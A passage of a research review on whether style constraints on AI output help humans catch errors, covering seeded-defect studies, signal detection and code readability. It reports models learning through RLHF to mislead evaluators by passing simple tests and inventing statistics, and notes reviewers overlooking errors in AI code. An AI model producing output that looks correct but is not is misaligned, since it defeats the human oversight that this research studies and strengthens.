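# Style constraints on AI outputs and the effectiveness of human review

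## What are style constraints, and how is review effectiveness measured?

A style constraint is a rule or reward that governs the form of an output (its length, division into parts, wording or layout) rather than what the output must achieve. For example, "use at most 200 words" is a style constraint, but "fix the login bug" is not. Developers place such constraints on large language models, the AI systems that generate text and computer code, partly to help the people who must approve the results.

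That approval has become routine work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed pull requests on public software projects. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before being merged into a program. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual figure for human authors.

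Reviewers miss many errors. Style constraints are meant to make errors easier to see by requiring output to be concise, modular and plainly structured. Testing whether they do requires a definition of each constraint and a sound way to count what reviewers find. The second is harder to develop.

### Concision, modularity and plain structure

Concision means leaving out whatever the reader doesn't need. Modularity means dividing the output into parts that each do one job, so a reader can check them one at a time. Plain structure means using ordinary words, descriptive names, and an order and layout that show how the parts fit together.

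Suppose a shop gives members 10% off, ships orders of €50 or more free, and charges €5 for shipping otherwise. An AI writes this:

```python
def total(items, member):
    t = 0
    for i in items:
        t = t + i.price * i.quantity
    if member == True:
        t = t - t * 0.10
    if t > 50:
        return t
    else:
        return t + 5
```

Under all three constraints the same program might look like this:

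```python
def subtotal(items):
    return sum(item.price * item.quantity for item in items)

def discount(amount, is_member):
    return 0.10 * amount if is_member else 0

def shipping(amount):
    return 0 if amount > 50 else 5

def total(items, is_member):
    amount = subtotal(items)
    amount -= discount(amount, is_member)
    return amount + shipping(amount)
```

Both versions wrongly charge shipping on an order of exactly €50. The second version puts the shipping rule in its own named function, where a reader can compare it with the shop's policy. The constraints also conflict slightly. Both versions have ten lines of code, because the extra function headers offset the lines saved by the shorter sum.

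Suppose a plan for moving a customer database reads, "To ensure a smooth transition, we will copy the records to the new server and point the website at it, deleting the old copy once this is done, and finally confirm that no records are missing." Concision removes the opening phrase. Modularity splits the sentence into four steps, each with its own test of completion, and plain structure numbers them in order as copy, redirect, delete, and check. The plan deletes the old copy before anyone has checked the new one, and the numbered list puts those two steps next to each other.

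A business report might contain the sentence "Building on strong momentum, the company delivered a robust 12% expansion in revenue, which reached €46 million against €40 million a year earlier." A concise and plain version is "Revenue rose 12%, from €40 million to €46 million." Both versions contain the same error, because the true rise is 15%. A modular report would keep the claim and its figures in the same paragraph instead of putting the figures in an appendix.

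The simplest way to impose a style constraint is to ask for it in the prompt. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) obtained six differently organised explanations from one model by changing the prompt. A developer can also train the constraint into the model through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and strengthens the behaviour that scores high. If the score includes brevity or clarity, the model keeps writing that way after training without being prompted to. A third option is to rewrite the output in a second pass.

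Rewriting an output is the best way to test the effect of form alone, because the underlying answer can stay the same, whereas a prompt or a training reward may change the answer too. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) restyled the justifications that models gave for their answers, and AI raters became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting did help when it added outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with other solutions to the same problem. In a side study, the AI raters' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 undergraduates, so the result raises a concern about human reviewers but doesn't establish how they would perform.

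### The chain from style to caught errors

Four things must hold for a constraint to pay off.

1. The constraint changes the output in the intended way. A word limit may remove filler, but it may also remove the one step that a reader needed in order to check the next.
2. The change alters how people read. They have to spend the effort they save on checking, and not simply finish sooner.
3. They catch more of the errors that are there.
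4. The gain exceeds what is lost elsewhere, in reviewers' time, in false alarms or in the quality of the work itself.

Agarwal and colleagues built a causal theory of code review from engineering blogs and Reddit threads. They offer two hypotheses for others to test. The first is that reviewers look less closely at code that seems clean and idiomatic, so they catch less. The second is that reviewers who are sceptical of AI code look more closely and catch more, but take longer. These hypotheses fit a general worry about fluency, the ease with which a text reads, which can make people more likely to believe a text whether or not it is true.

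### Planting errors and counting what reviewers find

To calculate what share of the errors a reviewer found, you need to know how many there were, and in ordinary work nobody does. Experimenters therefore plant errors, called seeded defects, and measure the share that the reviewer finds, called the catch rate. Software researchers call this share review effectiveness, and they use "efficiency" for the number of defects found per hour.

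The experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* is a good model of the method. They took three code changes from an open-source text editor and added defects until the small change had 3 and the two large ones had 9 and 10. Fifty developers, nearly all of them professionals, reviewed all three changes in a browser that recorded their time. One of the researchers then read every remark and counted those that were in the right place and could have alerted the code's author to the defect, so a complaint about style on the right line did not count.

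The small change let users rearrange the columns in a list of files. Two of its defects were off-by-one boundary checks, which a reader could spot within a single method. In the third, the code passed "to" and "from" to a method that expected them in the opposite order. This is a delocalised defect, an error that a reader can spot only by reading separate parts of the code together.

On average, the developers found 1.76 of the 3 defects in the small change, 3.16 of the 9 in one large change and 3.5 of the 10 in the other. They missed about two thirds of the defects in the large changes. They also tired or lost patience, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first large review and 21 on the second. Baum and colleagues randomized the order of the changes because otherwise whichever came last would have looked harder to review than it was.

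A researcher can test a style constraint this way by putting the same defects into two versions of an output that differ only in form and randomly assigning reviewers to them. Lim and colleagues also kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted errors in some of the explanations. This isolates the effect of layout on the reader, but it means the study cannot show whether a format makes the model more error-prone.

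Planted errors are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewing systems, which each caught between 30 and 71 of them. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. It is unknown how well such a set matches the errors in real papers. The same doubt applies to errors in AI output, which come from the same process as the convincing text around them, whereas Baum and colleagues inserted most of their defects by hand into code that people had written.

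### Catching more errors, or only suspecting more

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and flags 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The 8 wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted are wrong approvals. The 8 flags on correct outputs are false alarms, so the false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

The reviewer judged 84 outputs correctly, only four more than if they had approved everything unread. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 90% of the time, where accepting every answer scores 90%. Rejecting everything can score just as well. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), each participant saw nine faulty explanations and one sound one, so someone who rejected them all would have scored 90%. Zhu and colleagues address this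 problem with a balanced score, on which random guessing gets 0.5. They sort the answers by whether they are right and by whether a rater would have judged them correctly without the justification, then give the four groups equal weight.

The catch rate has a weakness of its own, since a reviewer can raise it just by flagging more. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

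d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A lower c means a more suspicious reviewer.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | Judged correctly (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| More suspicious | 16 | 20 | 76 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
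| More discerning | 16 | 8 | 88 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The suspicious and the discerning reviewer have the same catch rate, 80%. But the suspicious one is no better than the original at telling good work from bad, and makes four extra catches while raising twelve extra false alarms. Catch rates alone therefore don't distinguish these two reviewers. Baum and colleagues told participants to leave a remark even when unsure, which is sensible advice but also pushes everyone towards suspicion. They measured defects found, time and comprehension, but not false alarms, and Litvak did not count false alarms either.

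The confusion has misled researchers in other fields. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation, and early studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that when two of them re-analysed the data, players in all but two cases had become more suspicious of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. One of the exceptions had used different headlines before and after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues tested a new sample of 150 Indian adults, swapping the two sets of headlines between participants, and found no improvement. Training can improve discrimination, though. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a lesson on spotting AI-generated images raised d′ by 0.36 with no significant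 shift in the criterion.

The term "false positive" means different things in the original papers. In code review, and in Litvak's paper, it means a report of an error where there is none. Zhu and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that the rater accepts, because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. The reviewer in the worked example makes eight mistakes of each kind, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first sense and 40% in the second.

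A constraint could also help reviewers and still do harm. The number of wrong outputs that get through review is the total number of wrong outputs multiplied by the share that reviewers miss, which is 20 × 0.4 = 8 in the example. If a constraint raises the catch rate to 70% but makes the model worse at the task, so that 28 outputs in 100 are wrong, then 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 get through. The benefit has been cancelled by the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when its training demands legible answers as well as correct ones.

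### Why easier reading might mean better checking

The main argument for expecting a benefit comes from cognitive load theory. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine new information. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, distinguish three kinds:

- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the person already knows. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item; someone learning the alphabet has to assemble it from many squiggles.
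- Extraneous load comes from the way the material is presented. In the first version of the shop's program, the reader must remember that `t` starts as a running sum and later becomes a discounted price.
- Germane load is the working memory that goes to the material itself and not to its presentation. Sweller and colleagues once counted it as a separate addition to the total. They now treat it as a shift of resources, since experiments had shown that total load falls when extraneous load falls.

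On this account a style constraint lowers extraneous load and leaves more working memory for the substance. It cannot make the underlying problem simpler.

Applying cognitive load theory to review is an extrapolation. The theory is about learning, and a reviewer cannot trust the text the way a student can trust a correct example. Baum and colleagues measured their participants' working memory and found mixed results. Participants with a larger capacity tended to find more delocalised defects, though the correlation was modest (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and capacity had almost no correlation with finding other defects (−0.01). They also point to rival explanations, in which good reviewing depends on working actively or reading with discipline. If those are right, making the text easier may do little to improve review.

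Much of the research that people cite for readable output measured how clear readers found a text or whether they understood it, but did not count errors. Neither measure reliably shows whether readers will find errors. A reader might rate the second version of the shop's program as clearer and correctly predict that a €50 order comes to €55, which would earn full marks on a comprehension test, but still approve the code without comparing that €55 with the shop's policy. Readers may even prefer the format that helps them less. Lim and colleagues' 50 participants preferred explanations with explicit plans or subproblems, but plainer step-by-step explanations better supported finding the errors.

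*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies that compared ways of writing the same code. Forty-five scored how correctly participants completed tasks, mostly predicting a program's output, describing its purpose or answering questions about it. Thirty collected participants' opinions, and nine of those collected only opinions. Only ten asked participants to find and fix a bug.

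## Does AI output become harder to check when training does not reward clarity?

Style constraints would be unnecessary if models wrote easily checked output by default, but developers mostly reward models for other things, such as a correct final answer, code that passes its tests, or a reply that people like. The best-known experiment on how this affects human reviewers is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) and used models that are now very old. People judged a model's work less accurately after the model was trained than before, although the work itself had barely improved.

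### The 2024 experiment

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This is much cheaper than paying people to judge outputs at every step, but hurried people make mistakes, and the reward model learns those too. Wen and colleagues suspected that RLHF could therefore teach a model to produce output that looks correct but isn't, even if no developer intended it.

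The study used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages are about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In the second, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from a dataset called APPS. Each puzzle came with unit tests, 34 on average, which run the program on a given input and check the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder.

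For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot, which was mostly by writing a few simple tests (2.4 per program on average). A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

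Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, so they could not have decided in advance to go easier on one model.

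The table gives the share of all verdicts that were mistaken and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated the second figure only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong approvals, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
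| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For programs, wrong approvals rose by 18.3 percentage points after RLHF, so the share of incorrect programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. This happened even though they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten evaluators did worse on those programs, but with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

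### Did unclear code cause the misses?

The wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions, the small named functions that each handle one part of a job. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. It equals 1 plus the number of places where the code branches or loops. The first version of the shop's program scores 4, because it has one loop and two if-statements. In the second version, no function scores above 2.

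The programs became less modular after training, although the reward depended only on two test results. In one example, the model got the same problem wrong before and after training. The earlier program kept its main rule in a function called `check`, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The later program had no helper functions, only nested loops and if-statements. Evaluators resorted to writing tests, all of which it passed. However, it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

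It is tempting to conclude that the tangled style hid the errors, but the training changed several other things at the same time.

The most serious rival explanation is that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, and the reward had trained the model to pass simple tests. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests, which would have misled an evaluator even if the code had been perfectly clear.

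Obvious mistakes also disappeared. In one puzzle, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve a queue of people paying with 25-, 50- and 100-rouble notes. One line in the earlier program could read a position before the start of the queue, and evaluators rejected the program because of it. The later program was also wrong but had no error that obvious, and it passed all five tests the evaluators wrote.

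In the question-answering task, by contrast, RLHF arguably made the writing clearer. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and included quotations and statistics, some of them invented. Wrong approvals still rose by more than they did for programs, so tangled writing can't explain the increase.

Wen and colleagues also retrained the models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every APPS test. On a random 160 of the 250 problems, the models became more accurate, and wrong approvals rose far less than under the flawed rewards. Evaluators' confidence in their verdicts on programs also corresponded more closely to whether those verdicts were right. The study did not test versions of the same program that differed only in style.

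The perfect reward did not measure clarity either, so much of the damage in the main experiment probably came from rewarding the wrong thing rather than just from failing to reward clarity. But accurate rewards may not be enough to keep output easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained a model on correctness alone, its solutions to grade-school maths problems became harder for people to check.

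### How preference training came to favour long answers

RLHF also helps explain why chatbots became long-winded. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers when they are verbose, assertive or flattering. A reward model trained on such judgements learns to treat length as a sign of quality. The chatbot then learns to write longer answers, because adding words is easier than improving the content.

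In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and its answers became longer and worse. They also found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's apparent improvement.

The evidence has since become more varied, partly because of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers train these models largely on whether the final answer is correct. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716, about eight times as many.

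Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether three current reward models give higher scores to traces that a weaker reader can use. On problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved, the scores barely correlated with how useful the traces were to a weaker reader. Training against these reward models would therefore put little pressure on a model to write more or less legibly.

### Can weaker readers follow stronger models?

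The weaker readers in that study were two small language models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Roytburg and colleagues showed them the first 2% of a trace, then 4%, and so on up to the whole trace, and asked for the answer each time. If a(x) is the share of problems that the small models solve after seeing the first x% of the trace, then

transfer utility = the average of a(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100.

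A trace scores well if the small models can finish the reasoning from an early point. The problems came from competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and the logic puzzles in the American law school admission test (LSAT).

The headline finding is that more accurate models wrote less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The ranking of individual models is messier:

| Reasoning model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) |
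|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 (tied) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between overall ranks for accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17. With so few models, this is weak evidence that greater ability makes a trace harder to follow. The most accurate model ranked second to last in transfer utility, but the third and fourth most accurate ranked first and third.

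Length was a better predictor of how much a trace helped the small models. Longer traces helped more, with a correlation of 0.68, which fits the worry that a length limit may cut steps a reader needs. But length did not fully explain the ranking, which stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it.

Finding a mistake in someone else's reasoning is a different task from finishing it, so the researchers also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were right. On mathematics, traces from reasoning models with higher transfer utility were easier to check, with the small models raising fewer false alarms and catching more errors. On the logic puzzles, the small models raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. On the science questions, the apparent benefit vanished after adjusting for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science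 to check the facts.

The type of error also mattered. On mathematics, the small models judged GPT-OSS-120B's traces reasonably well when a larger model had planted the errors. They scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are justified. The score fell to 0.47 when the errors were GPT-OSS-120B's own, though those errors came from harder problems, which may explain part of the drop. All of these results are for small models as readers, and Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether people would find the same traces easy or hard.

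### What AI-written code looks like now

Wen and colleagues showed that one training method made one small model's code more tangled. Comparisons of AI and human code give a different impression, and the largest found AI code to be simpler. For that study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took about 507,000 functions from public software projects, gave three models the description and first line of each, and asked them to write the rest.

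The human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 4.0. The models' versions averaged between 4.5 and 6.9 lines, with a complexity between 1.8 and 2.5. The Java code showed the same pattern. The AI code was also more repetitive, with a smaller vocabulary of names and commands, and often included inputs it never used.

The AI code was better by the measures in a typical style guide, but a security scanner flagged between 6% and 20% of the AI Java functions, compared with 3% of the human ones. Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that the AI code may be shorter partly because it lacks error handling and neglects edge cases. That would make review harder, because the reviewer would have to notice missing code.

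The comparison also has two limits. The human functions had to work inside real projects, which may have had requirements missing from the description. The models were also already old in 2025, and one was a version of GPT-3.5 from April 2023.

Coding agents now change whole projects and submit the results as pull requests, so the size of the change may matter more than the length of any one function. Findings about these pull requests conflict. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that agents' pull requests add more code than people's, have longer descriptions, and more often combine several purposes. Combining purposes makes a change less modular, so the reviewer has to separate them before checking any.

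In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people and found almost no overall difference in size. All came from popular Python projects, and none was later than November 2025. Changes by Claude Code and Devin tended to be larger than people's, while GitHub Copilot's tended to be smaller. OpenAI's Codex had written about three quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the wider dataset, so the overall figure may mostly describe Codex.

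Looking only at merged changes could also hide the oversized ones, because reviewers may have rejected them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that Destefanis and colleagues found larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent had written them.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to have introduced a bug, and perhaps slightly less likely. But the method misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and agents may get easier work because developers often use them for repetitive, well-defined jobs.

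CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, found much worse results for AI-assisted code. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, it found 10.8 issues per pull request in 320 changes written with AI help, compared with 6.5 in 150 written by humans. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI-assisted changes. These figures come from a vendor that used automated tools to count the issues. But they cover problems present at the time of review, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted bugs that surfaced later, so both results could be right.

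Duplication is harder to judge from the change alone. An agent may write a neat new function when the project already has one that does the same job. Farrag cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which agents often missed chances to reuse existing code, though the study covered only one Python project.

Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, such as a function the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, because his automatic method misses many such references. These comments were more common in larger projects, but people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the problem is not clearly specific to AI. A rule that makes new code shorter or tidier would not help much, because the reviewer would still have to know the rest of the project.

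None of these comparisons gives people and current agents the same job in a real project. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to do that by having agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021, then comparing the complexity and duplication of the two versions. No results have been published yet.

### How people review agents' code

If AI code were unusually hard to check, reviewers might spend more effort on it or give up. Records of public projects provide some evidence of both, but it is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

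*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, however, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Much of the apparent neglect therefore reflects which projects use agents. Some reviewers also read a change and approve it without leaving a comment, which these records do not capture. Agarwal and colleagues' figures show that human review of agents' work became much more common by early 2026.

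People wrote different kinds of comments on human and agent pull requests. On human pull requests, 94% of their comments were ordinary review, a category that included remarks as brief as "looks good to me". On agents' pull requests, 66% were ordinary review and another 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test. A high comment count on an agent's pull request can therefore mean that someone was directing the work rather than examining it closely.

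The same caution applies to a finding in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 278,790 review conversations, of which 6,519 began with a person commenting on an agent's code. Those conversations ran 11.8% longer than the ones about human-written code, but the count includes the agent's own replies, and agents reply a lot. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer tried to get an agent to open a second pull request, which the agent had offered to do and then said it couldn't.

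Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human code asked for an explanation, such as why the author had removed something, compared with 17% on agents' code. The agents' code may have been clearer and needed less explaining, or reviewers may have seen little point in asking an agent for its reasons and told it what to change instead. The data fit the second explanation somewhat better, since bare suggestions, with no question and no criticism of the code, made up 33% of comments on agents' code but 12% on human code.

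Reviewers may also have asked less because they wrongly thought they understood. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer who writes a change by hand has to understand the surrounding code, or the change won't work. But a reviewer can approve an agent's change without discovering that they haven't understood it, as long as the code looks plausible and passes the automatic checks. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the project records can't settle it because they show what reviewers wrote but not which errors they missed.

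## Do reviewers find more bugs in readable code?

In experiments that give people different versions of the same program, descriptive names help people find a bug sooner, and a few compact patterns make people misread what the code does. These results so far support a narrower claim than most style guides make. It is much less certain that tidier code helps reviewers find more bugs, and the automatic readability scores that a developer might want to use as a training reward are weak evidence of whether it does.

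### How researchers score readability

Buse and Weimer published the first readability model for code in 2010. *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* (Holst and Dobslaw, 2021) explains how it works. First, 120 people rated 100 short snippets on a scale from 1 (least readable) to 5. Buse and Weimer then measured 25 features of each snippet and fitted a statistical model that uses them to predict whether people would rate a snippet above 3.14. The model gives each snippet a score between 0 and 1. Long lines, many identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and heavy punctuation lowered the score most.

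Later researchers used different features. Posnett and colleagues matched the same ratings more closely using only the number of lines and two measures of how much varied content the code contains. Dorn added visual features, such as alignment, and counted the English words in identifiers. Scalabrino and colleagues added wording features, such as the consistency of names and the readability of comments, then combined all the earlier models into one that predicted ratings better than any of them.

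All these models predict people's opinions of how readable code is. Buse and Weimer found that snippets with low readability scores had more bugs, but an automatic tool detected those bugs, so the result doesn't show that people miss more bugs in less readable code.

Complexity metrics are an alternative that needs no ratings. Cyclomatic complexity counts branches and loops wherever they occur. Cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017, also adds a penalty for nesting one branch or loop inside another. A loop followed by an if-statement has a cognitive complexity of 2. If the if-statement is inside the loop, it counts double and the total is 3. The cyclomatic complexity is 3 in both cases.

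### The scores predict reading time better than understanding

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tested cognitive complexity against data from ten earlier experiments, covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with cognitive complexity |
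|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 |

People took longer over complex code and rated it as harder, but they misunderstood it only slightly more often. The correlation between complexity and correct answers varied widely, from −0.52 in one experiment to 0.57 in another, where people did better on the more complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers may make up for difficult code by spending longer on it. A reviewer in a hurry may not take that extra time.

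Only one of the ten experiments asked people to find a bug, and it contributed data on how long they took but not on how often they succeeded. In the six experiments that scored correctness, people predicted outputs, answered questions or filled in blanks. The weak correlation of −0.13 is therefore no evidence about whether reviewers catch more or fewer bugs in readable code.

Other metrics did worse. Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 professional developers rate and answer questions about 50 Java methods, then compared the results with 121 metrics, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity. Only one metric correlated with reading time, with a coefficient of 0.11, and none was a good measure of understanding. Trockman and colleagues re-analysed the data using combinations of metrics and found a small but statistically significant correlation with understanding.

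The scores also miss improvements that developers make on purpose. Holst and Dobslaw describe two studies of code changes that developers said were improving qualities such as readability. In one, Pantiuchina and colleagues found that neither cyclomatic complexity nor the two best-known readability models adequately detected the improvements. In the other, Fakhoury and colleagues found that the readability score fell in some cases.

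Holst and Dobslaw also rewrote parts of an open-source Java library in a reactive style, in which the programmer describes a chain of operations that data will pass through. The new version had lower cyclomatic complexity, which should mean simpler code, but it also had lower readability scores. A model would therefore have learned to prefer or avoid the new version depending on which metric it was rewarded for. Students in an earlier experiment by Salvaneschi and colleagues had understood reactive programs better than conventional ones, so the readability scores may have been wrong.

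### Descriptive names shorten the search

Names are the best-studied feature. Oliveira and colleagues' review includes ten studies that asked people to find and fix bugs, and at least four of them were about names.

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, gave 72 professional C# developers short functions with one seeded defect each. One function is supposed to collect all the curly brackets in a text. In the version with single-letter names, `c` is the list of characters to look for and `d` is the list of those found. The code runs `c.Add(f)` instead of `d.Add(f)`, so it adds each bracket to the wrong list. With names like `brackets` and `found`, the faulty line would begin with `brackets.Add`, and a reader could see that something was wrong without remembering what `c` stood for.

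Each developer looked for a defect in one function with full words as names, one with three-letter abbreviations and one with single letters. The median times to find it were 85, 99 and 100 seconds, respectively. After adjusting for a few very slow searches, Hofmeister and colleagues estimated the advantage of full words at about 20%. The effect size was 0.32; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Abbreviations were no better than single letters, which suggests that the meaning of a name matters more than its length.

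Longer names can help even when the short ones are real words. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) recruited 88 Java developers, many of them students, for *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*. One program was meant to turn `text_in_notation` into `textInNotation`, but it called a function that lowercased the first letter of each word instead of capitalising it. That function was named `lowercase` in one version and `lowercaseFirstLetter` in the other. Developers found such defects 14% faster with the more descriptive names (effect size 0.27).

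The more experienced half of the developers took an average of 160 seconds with descriptive names and 208 with short ones, while the less experienced half benefited little. Descriptive names made no difference when developers looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without understanding the code.

Neither experiment measured what share of defects people catch, though. Every snippet contained a defect, and the participants knew it, so they had a reason to keep looking that a reviewer doesn't have. Without defect-free code, the experiments also couldn't measure false alarms. Both analyses left out people who never found the defect, and Schankin and colleagues also left out anyone who took more than ten minutes. In a real review, those failures would be missed bugs. Among the remaining developers, the number of failed attempts was about the same with both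 kinds of name.

*Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants fixed seeded defects in programs that used either abbreviations or full words for all names. The 100 participants were mostly students, but 16 were recent graduates who worked for software companies. The type of name made no overall difference to how long participants took or how completely and correctly they fixed the defects.

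This result conflicts less with Hofmeister and colleagues' finding than it seems to. Scanniello and colleagues let participants run the code and gave them a written report of each bug, along the lines of "the program cuts off the end of some email addresses", so participants only had to find where the bug was. A reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong, and descriptive names may help more with that.

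Scanniello and colleagues also watched six professional developers, who searched more methodically when the names were abbreviated. If this is common, clear names could make reviewers faster without making them more thorough. Agarwal and colleagues similarly suspected that people look less closely at clean code.

A descriptive name also has to be accurate. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six methods from real software did, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the methods, the original names did not help significantly, because they were poor or misleading. In the shop's program from earlier, a function called `discount` that returned the discounted price would mislead anyone who trusted the name. Automatically counting the English words in a name is far easier than checking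 whether they are accurate.

### Small patterns that people misread

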